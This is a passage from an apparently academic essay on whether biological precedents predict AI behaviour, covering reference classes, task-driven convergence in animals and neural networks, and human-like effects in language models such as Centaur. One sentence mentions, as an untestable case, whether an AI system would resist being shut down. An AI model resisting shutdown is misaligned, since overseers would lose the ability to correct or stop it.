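The rule assumes that, before we saw any cases, every frequency of the property was equally likely. It also treats the cases as independent, which animal species often aren't. If two species inherited a trait from one ancestor, they are closer to one case than two, and the rule gives a probability of only 2/3 after one case with the trait. Intelligence that includes language and science has evolved only once, so any rule about how such intelligence behaves comes from a single origin, however many people we observe.

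### The reference class problem

Statisticians face a version of the same choice, called the reference class problem. They often estimate the probability of something for one person from its frequency in a group, but every person belongs to many groups, and the frequencies differ. In *The Logic of Chance*, the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. He asked whether to recommend Madeira to an Englishman who has tuberculosis.

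The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. A narrower class is more relevant to the person but contains fewer cases from which to calculate a frequency. If we had good figures for English people with tuberculosis, we would use those and ignore the two broader groups. When we argue from a biological precedent to AI, the reliable figures must also apply to machines, so Reichenbach's rule will often have us use a rather coarse category.

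Venn's example also shows that choosing a grain isn't always enough. The categories "English" and "has tuberculosis" overlap, but neither is a finer version of the other. A language model may likewise belong to both "systems that learned from reward" and "systems that learned from human writing". If evidence from animals supports one prediction for the first category and evidence from people supports a different one for the second, we can't decide which prediction to trust just by making either category finer.

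Statisticians don't always pick a single class. They can start with the frequency in a broad class and adjust it as cases from a narrower one come in. For example, suppose that 35% of a coarse category has the property, and that we decide to give this figure the same weight as four cases. If both known members of the fine category have the property, the combined estimate is

(4 × 0.35 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.57.

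With 20 members out of 20, it would be 0.89. The weight of four is a judgment about how similar the two categories are likely to be, and a different weight would give a different answer. But this method lets someone use evidence from several grains at once, much as people unsure how finely to define consciousness can spread their credence over several definitions.

This improves our estimate of *p*, but it doesn't change *r* or make the AI system more likely to belong to the fine category.

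### Why people say "chair"

Everyday categories give some reason to expect a middle grain to do well. In 1976, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to list the features of things in different categories. People listed few features common to all furniture, many for chairs, and only a few more for kitchen chairs. Rosch called the middle level the basic level. People usually name things at this level, saying "chair" unless they have a reason to be more or less specific.

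Mark Gluck and James Corter later proposed a measure that helps to explain this. Their category utility measures how much better we can guess a thing's features if we know its category, and multiplies this by how common the category is:

P(c) × Σ [P(f | c)² − P(f)²].

Here P(c) is the proportion of things in category *c*, P(f) is the proportion of all things with feature *f*, and the sum is over all features. Each square is how often we would be right if we guessed "yes" as often as the feature occurs.

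Suppose that a house contains 100 objects, of which 40 are furniture, 20 are chairs and four are kitchen chairs. Only the chairs have a seat and a back. Twenty of the objects are painted, including eight pieces of furniture, four chairs and three kitchen chairs. Counting just these three features, the category utilities are:

- **Furniture:** 0.4 × [2 × (0.5² − 0.2²) + (0.2² − 0.2²)] = 0.17
- **Chair:** 0.2 × [2 × (1² − 0.2²) + (0.2² − 0.2²)] = 0.38
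- **Kitchen chair:** 0.04 × [2 × (1² − 0.2²) + (0.75² − 0.2²)] = 0.10

"Chair" scores best. We can guess slightly more about a kitchen chair, but there are too few of them for this to help much. The formula resembles the one for precedents, with P(c) replacing *r* and the improvement in guessing replacing *p* − *q*.

The comparison is encouraging but doesn't show that biological precedents have a good middle grain. Category utility adds up many features, while someone arguing from biology usually cares about one. If that feature were whether the object is painted, "chair" would score zero and "kitchen chair" would score best. People may also have kept the word "chair" because it is useful and dropped other groupings that weren't, so we can't treat familiar words as a fair sample of possible categories.

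The best grain also depends on what people know. Rosch and her colleagues had expected "maple" and "trout" to be basic categories, but the people they tested treated "tree" and "fish" as basic instead. James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor later found that experts on birds or dogs could list about as many new features for a particular species or breed as for "bird" or "dog". An expert can get a useful prediction from a distinction that means nothing to other people. Research on AI could likewise make finer distinctions useful if it identified which details of a system's design go with which behaviour. But that research would need to study AI systems directly, and what it found would reduce our need for evidence from animals.

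### When we can look at the system

*r* is a probability because we may not know whether the AI system falls in the category. Once the system exists, we can often find out, for example by checking whether it retrieves information according to context or whether new items interfere with old ones. Then *r* becomes 1 if the system falls in the category and 0 if it doesn't. For the middle category of the table, the shift would go from 0.20 to either 0.40 or 0.

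But someone who can test for the category can often test for the further property too. To find out whether a model confuses old facts with similar new ones, we can give it some of each and ask it questions about them. A few hundred questions would give us a good estimate of how often the model confuses them, and knowing how often people do would hardly change that estimate. The human precedent might have given us the idea for the test, as Shapiro thought comparing eyes could help a researcher, but we no longer need it as evidence.

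Szűcs and Selverston did something similar with lobsters. They blocked a current in a circuit and recorded how it reacted, rather than continuing to estimate this from models.

Precedents are therefore most useful where nobody can run the test. The system may not exist yet, as when people ask how AI will behave once it is far more capable. The test may be too dangerous, such as a test of whether a system would resist being shut down when it had the means to succeed. It may take too long if the property appears only after years of use. Researchers also do not agree on what would count as a test for consciousness.

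In the first of these cases, we can't inspect the system to see which categories it falls in, so *r* stays uncertain. In the others, we may be able to study the system and establish that it belongs to a fairly detailed category, even though we can't observe the further property. Only the chance that the regularity doesn't carry over from animals would then reduce the precedent's predictive gain. We would have few ways to estimate that chance, because we can't test the cases that would provide the evidence.

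## Task demands that make detailed outcomes recur

*E. coli* exposed to trimethoprim kept acquiring nearly the same mutations because only a few mutations helped. Animals and machines could come to resemble each other for a similar reason. If only a few designs can do a task, systems that do it will share many details, even if they have no common ancestor and nobody copied one from the other. A detailed outcome would then have a good chance of recurring in AI, contrary to Premise 2 of the dilemma.

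### Why a task might leave few options

Block's Disney Principle, from *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996), holds that the laws of nature limit the ways of making something that fits a given description. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but Block pointed out that a real thinker needs more structure than a teacup. As a "shot in the dark", Block guessed that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think.

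Natural selection and human design also make things similar, but Block thought that on their own they produce only superficial similarities. Pens don't dissolve in ink, for example, but there are no deep scientific laws of pens. The similarities are deeper when the job is hard and there are few physically possible ways to do it. An eye, for example, has to bring light to a sensitive surface without scrambling the light's pattern, and only some materials are transparent enough.

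Block therefore distinguished features that come from the job and the limits on how anything can do it from features that come from a particular system doing it. Block's example of the first kind came from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on how animals and people apply what they have learned to new cases. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit will probably try a similar one, but is less likely to try a very different one. In all the data Shepard examined, including pigeons' perception of colours and people's perception of Morse code, the probability fell roughly exponentially with the difference between the old case and the new one. If a certain difference halves the probability, twice that difference quarters it. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build the same curve into it. Block expected the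 next evolved creature, and even an all-purpose artificial one, to show this curve.

Toothache is an example of the second kind. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurized planes felt the pain of old dental work return when their sinuses expanded, if the work had been done without a local anaesthetic. Detecting injuries doesn't require anything like this, so we have little reason to expect it in a creature whose pain has a different physical basis.

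Block's view implies that the best level of detail for a precedent is one that describes how a system does its job but leaves out what the system is made of. But Block admitted that nobody knows how strong nature's limits are. It is also easy to assume a demand that doesn't exist, such as that pain must be distracting so that creatures attend to their injuries. Someone with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear would do better to ignore the ankle.

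Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed a related idea, the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Two networks that can sort the photographs are therefore more likely to resemble each other, and perhaps also the visual system of a monkey. On this principle, the best grain for a precedent depends on the difficulty of the task, because harder tasks support finer comparisons than easy ones do.

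Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one. The harder task therefore can't have more solutions, which they accept is a tautology. But the remaining solutions need not be more alike. Suppose the easy task is to name any number from −10 to 10, and the hard task is to name a number in that range whose square is 100. Only −10 and 10 solve the hard task. Two randomly chosen solutions differ on average by 6.7 for the easy task and by 10 for the hard one. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether harder tasks make solutions more alike.

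Cao and Yamins also warn that a structure may be widespread in nature for reasons unrelated to the task. A common ancestor may have happened upon one of many possible solutions, and its descendants may have kept it. An AI system that does the same task then need not have the same structure.

### Electric fish

The electric fish of Africa and South America are a good test because they acquired their electric sense separately. *Comparable Ages for the Independent Origins of Electrogenesis* reports that the two groups descend from dissimilar ancestors that did not produce electricity. Both groups now produce it, and they also resemble each other in body shape, nocturnal habits and the way individuals avoid jamming one another's signals.

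Soh and Kim, in *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2016), describe how weakly electric fish can jam each other's sensing. A fish produces an electric field with an organ in its tail and detects objects by how they distort the field. When another fish signaling at a similar frequency comes close, the two signals interfere and both fish sense their surroundings less well. A fish responds by changing its frequency.

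To move away from its neighbour's frequency, a fish has to know whether that frequency is higher or lower than its own. If the fish produces 400 cycles per second, the combined signal grows stronger and weaker four times a second whether the neighbour produces 404 or 396. The timing of the individual peaks distinguishes the two cases. If the neighbour's frequency is higher, the peaks come slightly early while the combined signal is weakening and slightly late while it is strengthening, and this pattern is reversed if the neighbour's frequency is lower.

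The biologist Masashi Kawasaki found that the African fish *Gymnarchus* and the South American fish *Eigenmannia* both use this relation between strength and timing. Each compares the timing at different parts of its skin, which pick up the neighbour's signal to different degrees, and neither relies on an internal copy of its own signal. But *Gymnarchus* makes the comparison in its hindbrain and *Eigenmannia* in its midbrain.

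The computation is a fairly detailed outcome, and it has recurred with different neural circuits. Knowing that both fish perform it, we would expect either one to change its frequency in the wrong direction if an experimenter reversed the relation between strength and timing. We could not predict this from knowing only that both fish avoid jamming. We also could not use the circuit of one fish to predict which kind of brain damage would disable the other. This fits Block's view that features of the design carry over better than features of the realizer.

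However, both are bony fish and inherited similar nerve cells and a similar basic brain. An underwater robot with an electric sense would face the same interference, but its engineers could give it an exact copy of its own signal to compare with what it receives. It would then not need to compare signals from different parts of its skin. The fish share this method partly because of the task and partly because of the nerve cells and brain they inherited.

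### Harder tasks in recurrent networks

Researchers can test the contravariance principle more directly by training many neural networks on tasks of different difficulty. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves and so can retain information over time. One of the four tasks was to store the latest signal, +1 or −1, on each input channel. Going from one channel to three raises the number of possible combinations from two to eight.

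For each task, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting points until all did about equally well. As they added channels, the networks' activity followed more similar courses over time, as the principle predicts, and the networks behaved more consistently on longer trials than they had trained on. But their connection strengths became less alike, much as the solutions to the harder number task were fewer but further apart. The result also depended on how the researchers measured similarity inside the networks, since a measure that compares patterns of activity but ignores how they develop over time did not respond to the same factors in the same way.

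If this holds more widely, hard tasks should make AI systems resemble animals in some detailed respects and not in others. We might be able to predict how a system's internal state will change during a task, but we shouldn't expect its wiring to look like a brain's.

All of these networks were of one type and learned by one method, so some of what they shared may have come from the training. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that a task can allow more solutions than ordinary training finds. The study trained one network, then trained others with a penalty for activity that could be predicted from the earlier ones. The new networks still did the tasks, but they tended to store information in constantly changing patterns of activity rather than in a stable one. Some did better than the usual networks under difficult, unfamiliar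 conditions.

Ordinary training doesn't always lead to a single solution. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions among networks with identical settings, and compared this to multiple realization. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same goal.

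This matters for biological precedents because evolution need not favour the same solutions as the methods engineers use to train networks. If ten trained networks reach the same solution, we may be able to predict that an eleventh will too, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an animal and a machine will share a solution.

### Grid cells

Rats have neurons called grid cells, each of which fires when the rat is at any of several places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018) reported similar patterns in networks trained to work out their location, and a team at DeepMind reported grid-like cells in a navigating network the same year. The task of tracking position seemed to have produced the same very specific outcome in rats and machines.

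In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete trained thousands of such networks with different design choices. Networks could learn to track their position without developing grid cells. Whether the cells appeared depended on details such as the exact form of the signal the network was trained to produce. The task of navigating doesn't determine that form, so researchers who knew about grid cells in rats could settle on one that gave the pattern they were looking for.

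*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, lists several later attempts to settle the matter. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues obtained grid cells at several spatial scales without training the network to produce such a signal. But they designed the training goals using theories about what would make a good internal map, so the experimenters' ideas still influenced the result. The same year, another group found that their virtual agents tracked position using other cells, not the grid cells. A further paper defended the view that the patterns have a general explanation.

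Even in rats, the regular pattern depends on the setting. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) cites an experiment in which rats explored a three-dimensional space and the places where their grid cells fired were irregularly distributed. "Has a regular grid of firing locations" may therefore be too fine a description even for one species. It is safer, though less informative, to predict that a machine that has to find its way without landmarks will have some kind of internal map.

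A reported match between a brain and a network is much better evidence that the task makes the outcome likely if the match persists when researchers vary every choice the task leaves open. One successful network can show only that the outcome is possible in a machine.

### One algorithm for modular addition

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach some limit *n*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 11 + 3 = 2. The task has no particular connection with biology, but it is simple enough for researchers to find out how a small network does it. They can then see how the answer to "do these networks do the same thing?" changes with how finely they describe the networks.

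Networks that learn modular addition place the numbers around a circle. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported two algorithms for the task. A "clock" network adds the angles of the two numbers, while a "pizza" network finds the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour clock, the point halfway between 11 and 3 is in the direction of 1 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 2, the right answer. If the two numbers are on opposite sides of the clock, the halfway point is at the centre and has no direction, so a pizza network should give a weaker signal when the numbers are far apart. Which algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its design, including whether it could learn how much attention to give each input.

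McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that a single, more abstract algorithm covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, so it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, which allows only 10, 23, 36 and so on, it must be 10.

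The networks use a looser version. Each group of neurons responds to a range of possible answers, and the right answer is the one that all the groups respond to. The networks do this even when *n* is a prime such as 59, where the theorem can't split the problem into smaller ones. McCracken and colleagues found the pattern in clock, pizza and simpler networks with one to four layers. They could usually replace the neurons' responses with fitted combinations of waves and still get every answer right.

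The networks differ in how many frequencies they use. A frequency is the number of times a wave repeats as the numbers run from 0 to *n*. For *n* = 59, one-layer networks with a fixed code for each number use all 29 available frequencies, whereas networks that learn their own code typically use between three and seven. A theorem in the paper helps explain why a few are enough. With ten random frequencies, the right answer has at least an even chance of outscoring every wrong answer by half or more. For an *n* ten times as large, 16 frequencies are enough for the same result. The theorem shows that this method works well, but not that a network has to use it.

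A follow-up paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), examined one of Zhong's clock networks and one of the pizza networks. In the layer where the two should have differed, both arranged the pairs of inputs on the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. The similarity held in hundreds of newly trained networks. But a design that joins the two inputs end to end, instead of combining them into one as the others do, arranged the pairs on a doughnut shape in four dimensions. The researchers point out that flattening the doughnut in a particular way gives the disc, and they count both as versions of one structure. That is reasonable for some purposes, but it describes the shared outcome more coarsely.

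| Description of the outcome | Networks that share it |
|---|---|
| Gives the right answers | All the designs |
| Combines several groups of possible answers | All the designs |
| Arranges pairs of inputs on a flat disc | Three designs out of four |
| Uses a particular set of frequencies | Varies between training runs |

The second row describes a real similarity in how the networks work, even across quite different designs. The third row depends on how the experimenter feeds in the numbers.

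A language model that has to do many other things may do modular addition differently from a network trained only on that task. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research finding that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B works out which month comes six months after August using the same base-10 machinery it uses for ordinary addition. A network that learns only modular addition doesn't need base-10 machinery, but a model that has to add all kinds of numbers can reuse what it already has. When comparing two systems, we therefore need to consider everything each has learned to do, not just the task they share.

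### Image networks and the visual cortex

The most impressive match between AI and brains may be in vision. Cao and Yamins describe networks that learned to label photographs without any information about brains. Researchers could still use these networks to predict how neurons in several visual areas of a monkey's brain would respond to new images. Untrained networks and earlier models did significantly worse. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) reports that networks that are better at the task also tend to match the brain better. The networks' early layers also develop units that respond to lines at particular angles, much like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in the first visual area.

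The recurrence isn't fully independent, because these networks were of a type that neuroscience had inspired decades earlier, even though their designers wanted to win image-recognition contests and mostly knew little about brains. Yamins and Nayebi add that even untrained networks of a good design often predict neurons' responses better than chance. Training does improve the match, however.

Researchers usually test such a match by trying to predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of many network units. Two systems can pass this test even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. For example, one system might have units for height and width, while the other has units for height plus width and height minus width. We can calculate each unit in one system as a weighted sum of the units in the other. Matching individual units is therefore a finer test than matching weighted sums.

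Yamins and Nayebi proved that for hard enough tasks, the coarser match, up to weighted sums of units, guarantees the finer match between individual units. Their result applies when two networks match up to weighted sums both just before and just after a layer's nonlinear step, such as turning negative values into zero. If the task requires the first network to use *m* of the layer's *d* units, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the layer's units must have individual counterparts in the second network. For example, if the layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 800, at least 80% of the units must have counterparts.

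A second theorem concerns minimal networks, which have no redundant units. If two such networks match at a late layer, they must also match unit for unit at the earlier ones, apart from rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They also think researchers should worry less about which similarity measure to use.

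If the theorems applied to brains and large AI systems, a shared task would guarantee a detailed resemblance, which would be a strong answer to the dilemma. But the theorems describe networks built from particular kinds of layer, and nobody has established that brains or large AI systems are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that brains may be, because spare neurons waste energy. They argue that large models may also use much of their capacity, since their predictions keep improving as they are made larger. Removing parts of a network and seeing what it can still do would be a more direct test. Yamins and Nayebi also note that learning might lead networks to the rare exceptions, though they see no particular reason to expect this.

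### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the bolder Platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data or type of input. A model trained on pictures and another trained on text would come to represent the world in the same way because both are learning about it. The contravariance principle concerns systems with the same task, so Yamins and Nayebi expect much weaker resemblance between models with different tasks.

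Huh and colleagues mainly measured this by comparing nearest neighbours. For a given photograph in a captioned collection, the method finds the ten other photographs that an image model represents as most similar. It then finds the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to that photograph's caption. If three of those captions belong to photographs among the first ten, the overlap is 30%. With 1,001 items, random choices would give an average overlap of 1%. The overlap tended to rise as models became more capable.

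Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores the same models got when the items were shuffled so that they no longer corresponded. The correction made little difference to how closely models matched on which items are neighbours, but it removed most of the apparent convergence on measures that compare the overall arrangement of all the items. Models also differed in how far apart they placed neighbouring items.

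Two models can agree on neighbours but not on distances. Suppose that one model places "dog" at a distance of 1 from "wolf" and 2 from "teapot", while another places it at distances of 1 and 50. Both have "wolf" as the nearest neighbour of "dog". From the first model, we can predict what the second will treat as most similar to a dog, but not how clearly it will distinguish dogs from teapots.

Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. Agreement on distances is therefore a finer outcome, and it recurs less often. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealized version of Huh's hypothesis requires agreement on distances, although the main evidence for it concerns agreement on neighbours. Showing that models agree on neighbours is not enough to conclude that they share one picture of the world, because that conclusion requires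 the finer agreement. The same paper reports that in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, the trend towards agreement in larger models weakened when the test required a closer match in lengths.

The measures can't all be ranked from coarse to fine. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* notes, measures of local and overall similarity differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Each measure treats some differences as irrelevant, so choosing a measure also means choosing what counts as the same outcome. The choice should depend on what we want to predict. If we want to predict which photographs a search engine will return first, we need agreement about neighbours, and disagreement about distances hardly matters.

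Even the agreement about neighbours may come partly from people rather than from the world. Models often learn from overlapping data that people have produced, so they may share human ways of grouping things.

### When an AI system faces the same task

This way around the dilemma works only if the detail comes from the task itself rather than the researchers' choices, and the AI system faces the same task with similar resources. Let *t* be the chance that the system faces the task with similar resources, and *c* the chance that such a system must have the detail. If systems that don't face the task never have the detail, the chance that it recurs is *t* × *c*. With invented values of 0.9 and 0.6, that chance is 0.54. If the fine category in the earlier table had this chance of recurring, its shift would rise from about two percentage points to 35, far larger than the shift for any other category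 in the table.

Both numbers have to be reasonably high, and for many outcomes that people care about, at least one is low or unknown. Edge detection is one of the better cases, though few people worry about AI because of it. Many animals and machines have to find the boundaries of objects in an image, and lateral inhibition helps with this and takes little computation. Shepard's curve may be another such case, since any learner has to decide how far to extend what it knows.

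The case for recurrence is more mixed for memory. A brain has too little room to keep an exact record of everything it experiences, so it may have to favour what is likely to be useful. A Mamba model also has limited room, so some of the same solutions might appear in it. A transformer that can look back at the full text faces a different problem, so human memory is a poor guide to what it will lose, even if it answers questions about a book as well as a person does.

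Long projects may also impose some common demands. An agent that writes a large program has to keep track of what it has finished, notice when something has failed and decide what to try next. We can expect any system that does this reliably to represent its progress in some form. People who do such work also get bored, take pride in it and worry about losing their jobs, but nothing in the task seems to require these feelings. Researchers don't agree on whether any task requires consciousness.

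Sometimes we can work out what a task demands without looking at animals. Block noted that one could discover Shepard's curve largely by thinking about the problem. Biological evidence then adds little. It is more useful when we can't derive the demand but find that several separate lineages have evolved the same solution. Electric fish are a good example, because few people would have predicted their method from the problem alone.

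As AI systems become more capable, they will take on more of the tasks that animals and people do, which should raise *t* for many outcomes. But they may have resources that no animal has, such as perfect copies of their own past states, and these can allow solutions that were never available to evolution.

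## Detailed resemblance learned from human data

Premise 2 of the dilemma, that finely described outcomes rarely recur outside their original setting, is most plausible when the source and the target arrive at the outcome separately. Language models instead learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they predict it better if they pick up people's habits, including some very specific ones. A model may therefore share a detailed outcome with people even if nothing about its task required it.

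A model can copy a human behaviour from examples of it, such as articles whose writers accept weak arguments for things they already believe. It can also copy the behaviour from descriptions, such as psychology textbooks' accounts of what people do in experiments. Neither is independent recurrence, but a copied outcome may still help us predict what the model will do.

### Memory for lists and facts

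Cao and colleagues found no human-like serial-position curve in language models. They also tested six other human memory effects, mainly on GPT-4.1. One was the fan effect. The more facts people learn about a person or place, the longer they take to retrieve any one of them. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 a list of 32 sentences that each put a person in a location, then asked which test sentences had been on the list. It was right 99.1% of the time when each person and location appeared in one sentence, and 91.5% when each appeared in two.

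In a larger test with made-up names, the number of facts per name ranged from one to 20. GPT-4.1 recognized 97% of the studied pairs when each name had one fact and 99% when each had 20, but the share of new pairings of familiar names that it wrongly accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. It therefore shares the outcome "more facts, worse retrieval" with people. The classic human finding is about speed, though, and we could not have used it to predict this pattern of errors. Copying probably isn't the main explanation, because the names were new and any system that retrieves by context can mix up similar items.

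Other human effects were weak or missing. People who study words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often falsely remember seeing "sleep". GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% of such lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words, while two smaller models rejected every lure. The word lists come from a well-known 1995 paper, so a model's training data may describe the effect, which could lead the model either to reproduce people's mistake or to avoid it. People also remember real words better than nonsense, but replacing words with nonsense strings reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 99.4% to 96.8%.

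One effect appeared partly in reverse. *The Interference Gap* (2026) compared people with DPR, a program that searches stored text for passages relevant to a question:

| Position in a list of 20 | People | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| First | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Tenth | 52.1% | 61.4% |
| Last | 84.7% | 68.3% |

People and DPR both did worst with items in the middle, but people did best with the last item and DPR with the first. Someone who used the human curve to predict DPR's errors would be right about the middle but wrong about which end had the fewest errors.

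Language models can develop the U-shaped curve without learning it from human prose. *Lost in the Middle* trained models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to recall whole lists tended to begin with the first item, while those that had to recall only the last few items did better on the most recent ones. Training on both tasks gave two of the three models a U-shaped curve. The third remembered nearly everything but began its recall from either end. The Mamba result can't show whether the curve was learned from people, because the version that produced it had also been trained on ordinary text.

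The same study found that the preference for early items depended on the model's design. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, also showed the preference, but T5, a transformer that reads the whole list in both directions, did not. In GPT-2 and similar models, the preference disappeared when the researchers disrupted attention sinks, which are early positions that receive far more attention than their content warrants. A model can therefore develop this human-like pattern without human writing to copy. However, some of the preference for recent items arose because the researchers asked about those items more often.

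### Believable conclusions

People are more likely to judge an argument valid when they believe its conclusion. "All dogs are animals, poodles are animals, so poodles are dogs" is invalid, but many people would accept it because poodles are in fact dogs. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists studies that found similar effects in language models. In one, models choosing between plausible and implausible conclusions favoured the plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises.

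Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models for the effect. They wrote 40 arguments and made three more versions of each by replacing the main words with nonsense, swapping the premises, or both. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief pointed to the same answer than when they conflicted (a standardized effect size of 0.66, medium by psychologists' standards). Twelve of the 14 models showed the effect. The gap was under 2 points in the best models and reached 46.9 points among the weaker ones.

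These figures may overstate the influence of belief, because Poddar and colleagues grouped the nonsense conclusions with the unbelievable ones. From their totals, we can work out how many arguments there were of each type:

| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Suppose a model ignores content, never accepts an invalid argument, and wrongly rejects one valid argument in five. It would be right 95.6% of the time when logic and "belief" agree and 85.1% of the time when they conflict, a gap of 10.5 points. A model that rejected every argument would have a gap of 52 points. Rejecting too many valid arguments could therefore produce gaps as large as those in the study. Comparing only the arguments about real things would be a fairer test.

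Even if a model really does prefer believable conclusions, it may not have copied that preference from human bias. True sentences are common in most of what people write, so a model that learns which sentences are likely may favour a true conclusion even if everyone it learned from reasoned perfectly. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes research that fits this explanation, in which models had learned ways of reasoning that did not depend on content, but these were entangled with their knowledge of the world.

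### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built to behave like people in psychology experiments. The team took Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. They wrote out each experiment in words so that Centaur could learn to predict each choice from the instructions and the person's earlier choices.

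Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the tenth of participants whose data they had left out of its training. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person had made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods.) Centaur predicted choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's answers to logic problems better than Llama did, although its extra training had included no experiments on logic.

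However, a model can predict a person's next choice without behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses machine A 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying out, and then chooses machine B 50 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts every choice after the first except the switch, but a player who followed this rule would never switch.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore made Centaur play such a game by itself, with its own earlier choices in place of a person's. In some runs it never adapted after the better machine changed. The original Llama adapted more like the comparison learner than Centaur did, though that learner was a simple mathematical model and not a group of people. Centaur also made many more errors than people did in a card-sorting test whose rule changes without warning.

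In a third game, Centaur matched people on the coarser outcome but not on the finer one. Binz and colleagues found that it earned about as much as people (an average of 54.1, compared with 52.8) and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that people made better choices as the game went on and that Centaur did not improve in a comparable way. Both findings can be true because two players can earn similar totals with different sequences of choices.

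Centaur may also rely more on patterns in people's choices than on the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order to always choose J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models did, although it should have predicted J every time if it was following the order. It did best with the original instructions, so it did not ignore them completely. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in people's earlier choices, and reports that Centaur did worse than the psychologists' models on some tasks without those patterns.

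Centaur behaved unlike people in tests outside its training data. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). People can usually recall about seven. The researchers could also prompt Centaur to give a reaction time of one millisecond, which no person could achieve.

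### What we can infer from a copy

If a model has copied a behaviour from people, we can often predict other behaviour that appears in the same data. A model that has learned to write like a nervous job applicant will probably apologize too much, because the letters it learned from contain both the nervous style and the apologies. It won't have the racing heart that comes with nervousness in people, because that depends on having a body.

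The chance that a regularity carries over from people to the AI system, *s* in the earlier formula, can be high for behaviour that the training data records and much lower for anything else. It also depends on later training, because developers often train models to reason correctly or to follow instructions, which may remove human habits that the models picked up from text.

Copying is more of a problem when we want to infer a hidden cause. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that an animal has a certain kind of short-term memory. Animals with it make a characteristic error with a probability of 0.8, and animals without it do so with a probability of 0.1. If we see the error, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, so the probability that the animal has this kind of memory is now 67%. A language model that has read many examples of the error might make it with a probability of 0.7 even without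 such a memory. Seeing the error then raises the probability from 20% to only 22%. (All these numbers are invented.)

When an animal's behaviour matches people's in great detail, coincidence becomes less likely and a shared cause more likely. But if a model has seen those details in its training data, copying explains even an identical match just as well as a shared cause does, so describing the behaviour in more detail won't necessarily help. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects that Centaur's match with human choices doesn't establish that human-like processes produce the model's choices. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as moving towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

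But a model that learns from people's behaviour may also develop some of the processes behind it. The networks that learned modular addition were trained only on numbers and right answers, yet they developed a method for working those answers out. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity became more closely related to human brain activity after its extra training, although they had not trained it on brain data. This is some evidence about what goes on inside the model, which behaviour alone can't provide, but it is far from showing that Centaur and people make their choices in the same way.

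### Mimicry and sentience

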